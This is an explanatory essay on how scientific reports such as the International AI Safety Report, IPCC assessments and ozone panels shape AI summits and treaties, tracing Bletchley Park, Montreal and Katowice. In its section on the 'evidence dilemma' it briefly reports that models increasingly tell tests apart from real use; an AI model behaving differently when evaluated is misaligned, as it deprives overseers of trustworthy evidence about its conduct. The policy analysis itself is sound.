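# How scientific reports inform AI summits, and what they change in government decisions

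## What a scientific consensus report is and why AI summits want one

In a scientific consensus report, appointed experts review the existing research on a question and agree on a text for the people who must decide about it. Climate and ozone negotiators have used such reports for decades. Since 2023, governments have also asked for them on artificial intelligence (AI), usually in time for an international summit. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023. An interim edition came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

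The governments that wanted the report struggle to keep up with AI and to get evidence about it. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second full edition, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into practice. Much of the evidence is held by the companies that build the systems. They know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how a model did in internal tests, but they publish only part of this. Outsiders can hardly repeat the work, since developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that industry also funds much AI research, which tilts it towards commercial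 uses and away from the effects on society.

### Assessing and recommending

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. It includes large language models and the agents built on them, which carry out tasks with limited human oversight. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts review existing research for decision-makers and state what is known, disputed and unknown. It is a consensus report if the experts agree on a common text, which may record their disagreements.

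Unlike a scientific report, a summit declaration is a political text that governments endorse but are not legally bound by. Summits also produce voluntary commitments, which are public promises by companies or governments that no court or regulator can enforce. In 2025, twelve AI companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, and most promises in this area are still voluntary.

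Calling a report a scientific consensus is a strong claim. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes generating evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus, by which he means a deliberate process that brings experts to general agreement or establishes where they differ. Bommasani, who belongs to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report's 2026 edition, classes the report as synthesis because its writers collect agreement that already exists. A disclaimer in that edition says the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. Readers therefore cannot assume that each of the hundred or so experts involved would endorse every sentence.

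Bengio and his co-authors make no specific policy recommendations. They assess how well safeguards work and how sure researchers are about that, but they don't tell governments to require them. Their chapter on risk management describes the practices that companies and regulators already use.

Other reports do make recommendations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends which safety research to prioritize, though it adds that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck to managing the risks. The panel behind AI100, a Stanford project that reports every five years, went further in November 2026 by asking readers to treat the direction of AI as a collective decision instead of a fate, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

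As chair, Bengio signs a report that favours no policy, but he also campaigns in his own name. In September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he described an "unprecedented threat" and accused the leading companies of offering no convincing technical solutions. CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* reports that he also wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems. It is unclear whether governments that dislike his campaigning will keep it separate from the report.

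### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and his colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that do nothing or do harm, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage. Waiting also does not reliably produce clearer evidence, because tests before release poorly predict how a model behaves afterwards, and models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

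One risk of acting early is that a rule may soon be outdated. Suppose a legislature attaches safety duties to every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. The rule looks sensible at first, because officials can measure computation before a model is released, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Then developers learn to get better answers by letting a model compute for longer each time someone uses it, a technique called inference-time scaling. A newer model below the threshold may now outperform an older one above it, yet the law still applies only to the older model, and amending it could take years. Some real governance schemes use such thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues warn that inference-time scaling may undermine them.

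Now suppose the same legislature waits for proof that AI can help a novice make a biological weapon. In the meantime, a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run it. A year later, a careful study finds that the model does help. No authority can recall the copies. Users can remove the safeguards more easily than from a model that runs on a company's servers, and they can use the model without being monitored. Companies have already faced a milder form of this problem. In 2025, several of them could not rule out, after testing, that their new models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards instead of waiting for proof of danger.

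Acting too late is the harder mistake to undo, because a legislature can repeal a bad threshold but nobody can take back published weights. That is a fair argument for moving early on this risk, but it does not apply to every AI rule, and open weights also benefit researchers with few resources. California and the European Union have both seen disputes over how much evidence should precede regulation. A scientific report cannot settle these disputes, but it can shorten the wait for evidence by putting scattered findings in one place and identifying the gaps.

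### What negotiators gain

The most modest benefit of a shared report is a common vocabulary. Delegates who have read it know what the others mean by general-purpose AI, and they can sort their concerns into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The agreement on terms is only partial, though. Bengio et al. use "systemic risk" for harm from the widespread use of AI across society, and they caution that the European Union's AI Act defines the term differently.

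More importantly, a consensus report gives delegates a shared baseline of facts. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues from the experience of climate change that a shared, science-based understanding is an important first step towards collective action among parties with different interests. Delegates can dismiss a company's safety figures as commercially motivated, or the findings of another government's institute as a national position, but a report that experts from many countries have reviewed is harder to dismiss.

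Ideally, no single state or company would own the baseline, and the International AI Safety Report comes fairly close. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated experts to comment on the 2026 edition. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also reviewed it, but the writers kept full discretion over the content. Still, the British Crown holds the copyright, and Britain's AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. The United States, where 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 originated, is not among the nominating countries listed in the 2026 edition.

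A record of expert disagreement also helps delegates distinguish what scientists dispute from what only politicians dispute. For example, some economists expect new jobs to offset those lost to automation, while others expect automation to cut employment and wages significantly. The early evidence in the 2026 edition shows no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. If a delegate claims science has settled that mass unemployment will happen, or that it can't, another delegate can cite the report to show that experts disagree.

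A consensus report also gives political cover to officials who already want to act, because they need something to cite when a finance ministry or an industry group objects. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, a study of how research reaches decision-makers, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) observed that people are more inclined to trust information when others already trust it. By that logic, a minister takes less risk citing a report that dozens of governments helped review than citing a think tank.

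All of this depends on rival governments accepting the report, which is easier when it gives no policy advice. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports the AI100 panel's finding that states have little consensus on the direction of AI governance and increasingly frame it as a national security issue. The European Union has mandatory requirements, while the United States has leaned on voluntary frameworks. If a report recommended licensing frontier models, every government opposed to licensing would have a reason to attack its evidence. Cash and his co-authors describe how opponents of an assessment's implications play up its uncertainties to damage its credibility. Without a recommendation, governments have less reason to do this, and those with incompatible laws can accept the same facts.

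The findings in a report meant to be neutral can still favor some policies. The 2026 summary, for example, has a heading that describes layering several approaches as something that "offers more robust risk management", which is close to advice. Cautious reports may also leave out what governments would most like to learn, which is whether their policies worked. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) raises this problem with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Government representatives must approve the IPCC's reports, and the paper argues that the panel as now constituted will find it difficult to assess the successes and failures of climate policy. The AI report doesn't need government approval, so future editions should be freer to evaluate government policies.

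### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Why do some assessments move decisions while others gather dust? The usual answer comes from research on environmental policy. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, concluded that efforts to bring science into decisions are more likely to work when they raise the credibility, salience and legitimacy of the information at the same time. The 2002 working paper, by most of the same team, defines the terms:

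- **Credibility** is whether the user finds the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Few ministers can check this themselves, so they go by who took part and which organisations stood behind the work.
- **Salience** is whether the information bears on a choice the user actually faces, at the time she faces it.
- **Legitimacy** is whether the user thinks the process was fair and took account of the values and concerns of the different parties.

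Each audience judges these for itself, so one government may accept a report that another rejects. A serious shortfall in any one of them can be enough to make a report fail. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that held little interest for its main intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity convention, and they largely ignored it. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries began to question a process that included too few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world.

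The evidence for this scheme is a set of case studies, one of which compares how local districts managed an aquifer that farmers across the US Great Plains share. In southwest Nebraska, a local water district and a county adviser brought farmers, state officials and hydrologists together over many years to build models of the aquifer. The farmers and officials chose the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do, and the scientists kept their peer review. Several Texas districts had no such go-between. By the late 1990s their managers were ready to regulate pumping but lacked the information to convince their constituents. Cash and colleagues admit that they have no formula for the right balance, and managing an aquifer is very different from running an AI summit, so their terms are easier to apply to summits than their findings.

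They also found that raising one quality can lower another, and the conflict between salience and credibility is unusually sharp for AI. An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, partly because reviewers examine the drafts so thoroughly. If scientists had begun such a cycle when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they would finish in late 2028 at the earliest, with a report on systems that few people still used. The International AI Safety Report comes out roughly once a year. To keep that pace, its writers may draw on work that has not passed peer review, as Bommasani notes, and they rely on their own judgment of a source's originality, impact and transparency. This gives officials a text they can use at the next summit, but it also gives sceptics an easy objection.

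Involving governments in the drafting creates a similar dilemma. Their presence makes the questions more relevant and may make the process look fairer, but a text that looks negotiated loses authority as science. Excluding them completely, Oweke argues, may make the findings irrelevant to policymakers. Any new panel modelled on the older ones faces this choice, including the Commission on Frontier AI that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes, with the climate, biodiversity and ozone bodies as possible models.

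### When a commitment follows a report

If governments sign a declaration a month after a report that meets all three standards, the report did not necessarily cause it. Bommasani describes the six IPCC assessments as "closely tied" to international climate policy such as the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, but a close tie does not establish what caused it. Governments that already mean to act are the most likely to commission a report. A security incident can prompt both the scientists' warning and the ministers' promise. A summit host also needs something to announce, with or without a report.

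Political scientists distinguish two ways research can influence policy. In concrete use, a finding directly shapes a particular decision. In conceptual use, ideas gradually change how policymakers think. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, a study of policy trials, concentrates on conceptual use and on what decision-makers think, because so many variables interact that an effect on actual decisions is hard to demonstrate. The same difficulty applies to every AI summit, where research may gradually influence policymakers' thinking but leave almost no written record of it.

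One sign that a report influenced a government is a distinctive phrase or category that appears first in the report and later in a declaration or law. Common words such as "safety" are not evidence of influence, and the origin of any shared wording needs checking because it may have come from governments. The 2026 edition, for example, explains its focus on frontier risks by quoting the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, so the scientists took that language from the governments.

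A stated reason is better evidence, such as an official explanation that cites a particular finding in support of a particular clause. But the official may have cited the finding to justify a decision she had already made. The most persuasive evidence is a change in a government's position after it received the report, with a record of its earlier position and no election, incident or commercial pressure that explains the change better. Successive drafts and negotiators' testimony can help establish whether the report caused the change. If negotiators had settled a clause before the scientists delivered their text, the report did not produce that clause, however closely the two agree.

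## Ozone and climate: the assessments that AI reports are compared with

The ozone treaties are the usual example of governments acting on scientific reports, and the dates are clear enough to check how much the reports influenced governments. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. This ozone shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. Halons, gases used in fire extinguishers, release bromine, which has much the same effect.

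### Ozone: cuts before proof

On 22 March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised to cooperate on research and to take "appropriate measures", but set no limit on any gas. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had dropped steeply since the 1970s. Existing models had not predicted this "ozone hole". Some researchers blamed it on chlorine from CFCs, others thought that changing winds were bringing in ozone-poor air, and a few suspected the solar cycle.

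Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established what was destroying the ozone over Antarctica. Research aircraft were still flying there that month to find out. Negotiators mostly set the Antarctic ozone hole aside and relied on the older prediction of a slow, worldwide loss of ozone. In the preamble to *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties describe their controls as "precautionary measures" and tie the eventual elimination of ozone-depleting gases to "developments in scientific knowledge".

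The aircraft data showed ozone falling where a reactive form of chlorine rose. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists that NASA had organised with other agencies, concluded that chlorine from man-made chemicals was mainly responsible for the hole. The panel also re-examined old measurements and found that ozone over the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by roughly 2% to 3% between 1969 and 1986.

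Governments then tightened the limits twice, in London and in Copenhagen. The table gives the required cuts for industrialised countries, measured against 1986 levels. Developing countries with low consumption had about ten more years to comply, and the parties could make exceptions for essential uses.

| Agreement | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | No limit | No limit |
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from mid-1989, 20% cut from mid-1993, 50% cut from mid-1998 | Freeze from 1992 |
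| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% from 1997, full phase-out from 2000 | 50% cut from 1995, full phase-out from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, full phase-out from 1996 | Full phase-out from 1994 |

The negotiators of 1987 had planned for this in Article 6. Its original wording, printed in the East German law gazette Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), obliges the parties to assess the control measures from 1990 and at least every four years after that. They must use the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. The amended version in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* extends this duty to the controls that governments added later. The first scientific assessment under the Protocol came out in 1989, a year before the London meeting, and the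 second in 1991, a year before the Copenhagen meeting.

An assessment could also lead to new limits quickly. The parties can tighten the limits on a gas that the treaty already covers by adopting an "adjustment", which needs a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Only adding a new gas requires an amendment, which each state must ratify for itself. The London and Copenhagen meetings sped up the CFC and halon cuts by adjustment and added further chemicals by amendment.

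### Consensus or cheap substitutes?

Governments may have agreed in Montreal mainly because doing so cost little. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest of them were already looking for replacements. A company that owns a substitute can profit from a ban on the cheaper original. For the United States, the expected harm from extra skin cancers also far exceeded the cost of replacing CFCs, so cutting CFC use made sense even if other countries did little.

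The treaty's text supports this explanation in several places. The parties had already agreed in 1987 to help developing countries pay for "substitute products". The *Montreal Protocol* originally acknowledged in its preamble only that these countries need special provision "for these substances", but the parties later amended the preamble to promise them additional money and access to technology. They set up a fund for this purpose in London. China and India, which had stayed outside the treaty, joined soon afterwards.

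Cost also influenced the schedules. At Copenhagen, the parties agreed to end industrialised countries' use of CFCs in just over three years, but they allowed those countries to use shrinking amounts of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) until 2030. HCFCs also damage the ozone layer, though less, and industry needed them to replace CFCs. Such a long phase-out is hard to explain by the science alone.

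But cheap substitutes do not explain the timing as well. In early March 1988, the head of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel reported in the middle of the month, and before the end of it DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its costs can hardly have changed in three weeks. A recorded position that changes after a report arrives is the kind of evidence described as most persuasive in the first section, although this position was a company's and not a government's. DuPont also knew that its market would shrink, because the treaty was already in place.

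The amended preamble calls ozone depletion a "scientifically established problem", a phrase missing from the same clause in the 1987 text. Most plausibly, affordable substitutes made a phase-out possible, and the assessments persuaded governments to complete it and to do so sooner. Substitutes improved over the same years, so nobody can say exactly how much the substitutes and the assessments each contributed. Governments made the 1987 commitment without a consensus on the ozone hole.

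### Climate: how the IPCC makes a report

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, has a much heavier procedure. Its members are governments, and the scientists who write its reports work in three groups, on the physical climate, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to limit warming. The IPCC (2013) lays down these steps in its rules:

1. Governments, observer organisations and the bureau, the elected officers who run the work, nominate experts for a scoping meeting, which drafts an outline. The member governments then decide whether to have the report at all, and they agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget.
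2. Governments and observer organisations propose authors. The bureau of the working group selects them, looking for a range of scientific views and regions and a mixture of newcomers and experienced authors.
3. The authors write a first draft, mostly from peer-reviewed literature. They must identify competing views that have significant scientific support.
4. Experts review the draft, normally for eight weeks and for no less than six.
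5. The authors revise it, and governments and experts review the new version for at least eight weeks, together with a first draft of the Summary for Policymakers. Each government sends a single set of comments.
6. The authors prepare the final draft, and governments comment once more in writing on the summary.
7. Government delegates meet to approve the summary line by line and to accept the chapters behind it.

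Delegates approve the summary line by line, but they accept the chapters without discussing and agreeing on each line. By accepting the chapters, governments signify that they give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, according to a factsheet from the IPCC (2021). Authors may afterwards change the chapters only to correct small errors or to make them consistent with the summary. A negotiated summary can therefore alter the scientific text beneath it, but authors must list the changes in writing.

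Governments must also agree on the timetable of the six- to seven-year cycle, and in late 2025 they could not. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), some governments wanted the next reports in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to study them before approval. Both groups said they were protecting developing countries. The governments agreed only that work could continue through 2026, and they postponed the decision on the timetable to their next session.

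Line-by-line approval usually takes a week. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* draws on sessions she observed between 2014 and 2022. The delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing the authors on a podium. A sentence appears on the screen, and if nobody asks for the floor, it passes. If a few delegates object, the chair may send them to talk to the authors at the back of the room, in what participants call a huddle. If many object, the chair sets up a contact group under two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, which can take days. If some delegates are still unhappy when the sentence comes back, the panel can record their view in a footnote or in the minutes, or delete the sentence.

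The authors have no formal veto, but they judge whether new wording still agrees with the chapters, and the panel would face severe criticism if it changed a sentence against their will. At one session, governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, according to the philosopher John Broome, who was one of them. He says the delegates suddenly became more cooperative and the two camps reached agreement the next day.

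### Does approval bind governments or dilute the findings?

Supporters of approval think it binds governments. Rajendra Pachauri, then the panel's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that all governments had approved the latest report and so "have full ownership of its contents". A delegation that has agreed to a sentence should find it awkward to dispute it in climate negotiations a few months later. Campaigners have also started to cite the approved summaries as evidence in court.

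Approval also gives more countries a say. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of how the IPCC writes about climate change, found that 60 percent of the people who drafted the summaries of its last two full assessments came from only 14 countries, and about a third came from the United States, Germany and Britain. Delegates from developing countries can use the approval session to challenge a framing that their scientists had little part in. De Pryck adds that most government comments make the text clearer, and that some provide a needed test of theoretical statements against reality.

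The main evidence that approval dilutes the findings is what governments have taken out. In 2014 they fought over whether the summary should include a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emission cuts, had worked. Several governments wanted neither included, and both mattered to the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. Some authors later complained that the summary for policymakers had become a summary by policymakers. Governments have also opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" in report outlines, long before the approval session. Authors who know which sentences will cause trouble may leave them out themselves.

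Line-by-line approval seems to bind governments less than its supporters suggest. In October 2018 the United States let the summary of the report on 1.5 °C of warming pass, then had the minutes record that approval did not mean endorsement of all its findings. Approval also does limited damage when it dilutes a summary, because the chapters keep most of what the summary loses, although few policymakers read them. Some researchers therefore want to publicize the chapters and technical summaries more, or to move the most political questions to bodies outside the IPCC. The ozone panels never had line-by-line approval, and their assessments preceded the deepest cuts of any environmental treaty. This comparison shows that a scientific assessment can influence governments without such approval, but not that approval is harmful, because replacing CFCs was far easier than replacing fossil fuels.

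### From the 1990 report to the 1992 convention

The IPCC published its first report in 1990. *The Politics of Approval* describes a fairly friendly three-day meeting on the physical science, attended by delegates from 35 countries and lobbyists from the oil and coal industries and environmental groups. The lobbyists could also propose wording. The session on the overall synthesis went much worse. The US delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, the Soviet delegation wanted to mention possible benefits for farming, and the Brazilian delegation brought a new study that disputed the figures on deforestation. The session ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other on the podium. The panel then made consensus its formal rule, and by 1993 it had added a requirement for line-by-line approval.

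The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, stated with certainty that human emissions were raising the concentrations of greenhouse gases. It also said that measurements would probably not show the resulting warming unmistakably for at least a decade. The UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a treaty that December, and governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in May 1992. The convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that avoids "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". It set no binding emission limits for individual countries. The Kyoto Protocol later introduced such limits for industrialised states.

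Governments had a climate treaty in mind before the IPCC wrote the report. When they founded the panel in 1988, they asked it, in a mandate that Bommasani quotes, to consider elements for "a possible future international convention on climate". The report calculated how far emissions would have to fall to stabilise concentrations, which became the convention's aim, but politicians and scientists had both discussed stabilisation earlier. The report probably gave the negotiators common facts and a reason to start in 1990. There is little evidence that it determined what they signed, and the lack of binding limits suggests that other interests had more influence.

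Later reports sometimes shaped negotiations and sometimes followed political decisions. In 2007, climate negotiators in Bali considered a figure from an IPCC report that suggested how to divide emission cuts between rich and poor countries. They rejected the proposal, but it shaped their discussion. Governments agreed on forest rules in the Kyoto Protocol for political and economic reasons, then asked the IPCC for a report, which supplied a scientific method for applying the rules. The 1.5 °C limit also began in politics. Few scientists had studied it before governments put it into the Paris Agreement in 2015 and invited the IPCC to report on it.

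### Katowice: "welcome" or "note"

The IPCC's report "Global Warming of 1.5 °C", finished in October 2018, found that the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% by 2030 to keep warming below 1.5 °C. Two months later the parties to the climate convention met in Katowice, Poland, where their scientific advisory body had to agree on a sentence about the report, which the chair's draft "noted".

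On 8 December the Maldives, speaking for small island states, asked the body to "welcome" the report instead. The least developed countries, the European Union, Norway, Canada, South Africa and several others agreed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018* (2018). Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia objected. The United States was ready to accept the chair's draft, and its delegate repeated that accepting an IPCC report did not mean endorsing its findings. REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018), which reproduces the statements, notes that these four countries include the world's three largest oil producers. Climate Home News' *Climate science on 1.5C erased at UN talks as US and Saudis step in* reports that supporters of "welcome" replied that the parties had commissioned the study themselves.

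Someone then proposed to "welcome the effort of the IPCC experts", and many delegations refused. After two and a half hours, the body postponed the matter to its next session. Eco-Business' *COP24 key outcomes agreed at the UN climate talks in Katowice* attributes the postponement to the climate-vulnerable countries, who apparently preferred no text to a weak one. In a statement quoted in *200 countries in climate summit ‘welcome’ scientific report*, the US State Department said it had refused because welcoming the report "would denote endorsement".

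Ministers from Sweden and Costa Rica took over the question in the second week, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–15 December 2018* (2018). In the final decision, published in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019), governments thanked the scientists for a 1.5 °C report "reflecting the best available science" and invited countries to use it in their discussions, but welcomed only its "timely completion". They avoided saying that they accepted its findings, although elsewhere in the same decision they welcomed a report on climate finance, and "in particular its key findings".

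The argument over the two verbs was about whether later negotiators could treat the findings as an agreed starting point. Neither verb would have obliged any country to cut emissions. The argument continued in Bonn in June 2019, where small island states, Latin American countries and the least developed countries proposed two workshops on how countries should respond to the report. Saudi Arabia, which questioned the underlying science, rejected them, according to Climate Diplomacy's *Bonn climate talks* (2019). The outcome was five short paragraphs, UNFCCC's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2019), in which the advisory body again praises "the best available science" and declares its work on the subject finished. The objectors had kept the findings from getting a formal place in later talks.

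A finding from the 2018 IPCC report on 1.5 °C of warming later entered a summit decision. At Glasgow in November 2021, governments wrote that limiting warming to 1.5 °C requires a 45% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030, a figure distinctive enough to trace to the report. The United States would not welcome the finding in 2018, but it had a new president by 2021, which helps explain why it accepted the finding then.

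### What carries over to AI

The IPCC's procedure would be difficult to run fast enough to keep up with AI, though people who propose an IPCC for AI tend to be thinking of its authority with governments. The two main reviews alone take at least 14 weeks, before the last round of government comments and the approval session. For an annual report, those reviews would take up more than a quarter of the year. Even the 1.5 °C report, which covered a single question, took almost three years from invitation to delivery. Slow reports do less harm in atmospheric science because the behaviour of a CFC molecule doesn't change from decade to decade.

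The ozone treaty offers a better model for a fast-moving subject. Its parties agreed to modest limits, a date for the next assessment and a way to tighten the limits without a new treaty. An agreement on AI could copy all three, but assessments would have to be much more frequent than every four years. Governments would also have to let a majority bind them, which would be hard to accept for states that regard AI as a matter of national security.

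Private data is a more serious obstacle. Anyone with a suitable instrument can measure ozone, so governments did not need DuPont's permission to find the ozone hole. The treaty could also define consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and count it in tonnes. AI has no comparable unit of danger, and Bommasani notes that there is very little evidence even on what people use the models for. An AI panel would need a right to see company records, which the ozone scientists could largely do without.

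The small number of AI developers is more encouraging. A handful of companies in a few countries develop frontier AI, much as a small group of chemical companies made CFCs, whereas almost every household and business in the world causes carbon emissions. An agreement among those few could cover most of the problem, at least until others catch up or copy openly published models. But with so few countries involved, one government can undermine the agreement by staying out. Whether states act on facts they all accept depends partly on how sure they are of where the danger begins, which experiments on thresholds have tested.

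The biggest difference may be that CFCs had a replacement, so a country could give them up and still have refrigerators. No harmless product does everything frontier AI does, so a government that restricts it has to give up some of the benefits or trust that safeguards can remove the risks. In 1990 the parties to the ozone treaty set up a separate panel of engineers and economists to report on alternatives and their costs, and it still reviews requests for exemptions. A similar panel for AI could assess which safeguards work and what they cost, since governments will ask about both before they agree to any limit.

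## Bletchley Park 2023: governments commission a report

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 people attended, including government leaders and ministers, company executives, academics and members of civil society. Vice President Kamala Harris led the American delegation, and China also took part.

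Britain chose the risks of frontier AI as the subject well before the summit. In September it published five objectives, the first of which was a shared understanding of those risks. In the last week of October it released a discussion paper on them, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech about them, and seven AI companies published their safety policies.

### What governments acknowledged and what they undertook

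Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they acknowledge that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and that the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do. They are most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also accept that many of the risks are "inherently international in nature" and that companies building unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

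The signatories promise much less than they acknowledge. On frontier risks, they resolve to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Their agenda is to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding of these risks", maintain it as capabilities grow, and have each country write its own risk-based policies, which may differ with national circumstances and laws. They also promise to support an international network of safety research, but they only "encourage" companies to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

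In the Bletchley Declaration, no government accepted a limit on any AI system or a date for any law, and the phrase "as appropriate" let each government decide whether to act at all. The Vienna Convention on ozone was just as open-ended, but unlike the Declaration, it was a legally binding treaty.

### The mandate for a "State of the Science" report

Britain proposed the report and, as chair of the summit, announced it a day after the Declaration in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (UK government, 2023). The Declaration itself had not mentioned one. All the countries present welcomed the idea and agreed to support the work. The British technology ministry commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. He had won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, and sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board.

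Bengio and the academics he recruited had a narrow mandate to summarise the best existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI and identify priorities for further research. They would not produce new material or make policy or regulatory recommendations. They had to publish before the next summit, about six months away. Britain also hoped the report would help the UN, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and other bodies already working on AI.

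Because the report could not include new material, its writers would not test models themselves and could assess only what companies and researchers had made available. Governments at Bletchley Park did not say what kind of agreement the report might serve, whereas they had founded the IPCC with a possible climate convention in mind.

The report has sometimes given advice. The conclusion of the interim edition argues from the precautionary principle that there is "an urgent need to broker consensus" and that societies should spend more on studying and reducing the risks. This is a recommendation about priorities, though few governments would object to it. The writers also decided the scope themselves, covering general-purpose AI as a whole but concentrating on the most advanced systems.

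### How Bengio and his writers produce the report

The UK government published the report's working rules in February 2024 as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. British officials said they had drawn on practice at bodies such as the IPCC, and Bengio names the IPCC as an inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. But the rules give the chair far more power than anyone has at the IPCC. As chair, Bengio decides the report's scope, who writes it and what it says, including the final wording.

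He first appoints a writing group, which drafts the text, and a group of senior advisers, established researchers who give the writers direction and comments. The 2026 edition had more than 30 writers, including two lead writers and three chapter leads who organised the work. Specialists outside the team read early drafts before the writers combined them into one text.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to the summit can nominate one member, as can the EU, the UN and, since the 2025 edition, the OECD. Governments have interpreted "expert" loosely. The July 2025 members named in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* list include Canada's chief science adviser, a Chinese professor of AI, a Sony executive nominated by Japan and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. Under the 2024 rules, the panel meets at least twice for each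 report and comments on drafts, and the secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits.

The chair and the secretariat then try to bring the panel to agreement. If they fail, Bengio decides. Members who still disagree with the near-final text can ask for their view to appear in a footnote or an appendix. These procedures formally covered only the interim and first full editions, and Britain said it would review them before later reports. The 2026 edition states that the panel gave "technical feedback only".

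Company review has changed the most. In the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) explains that he excluded companies from the first round to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited them to submit evidence for the next edition, because they had driven most of the recent progress and had done some of the research on risk that the report cited. The list of company reviewers in Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, but not OpenAI. A year later, OpenAI had been added and Zhipu was no longer listed.

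The table compares the three editions. The figures for reviewers are counts of the organisations that each edition names.

| | Interim, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second full edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts involved | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Who nominated the panel | 30 countries, EU, UN | 30 countries, EU, UN, OECD | 29 countries, EU, UN, OECD |
| Company reviewers | None | 14 | 18 |
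| Civil society reviewers | A handful, all based in Britain | 19 | 30 |
| Risks covered | Broad, from bias to loss of control | Broad, from bias to loss of control | "Emerging risks" at the frontier |

The United States is missing from the 2026 panel, though it still had a nominee in July 2025, when work on the new edition was under way.

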